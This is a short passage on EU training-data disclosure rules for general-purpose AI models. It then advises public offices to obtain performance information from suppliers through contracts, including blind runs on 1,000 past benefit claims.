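The EU already requires some disclosure about data coverage. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, for which the Commission provides a template. Developers of older models have until August 2027. An analyst can learn from such a summary that a model was trained mostly on English text, which is a reason to check its claims about Portuguese law, but finding out how often those claims are right requires tests.

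An office that buys a system in 2026 therefore has to obtain much of this information through its contract. Yorke recommends that public bodies ask suppliers how the configuration, any excluded test cases and the review procedure affect the results. The benefits office could also require each supplier, as a condition of the tender, to run the same 1,000 past claims without seeing the decisions and hand over the recommendation and score for each. The office could then calculate the figures in its system record itself.
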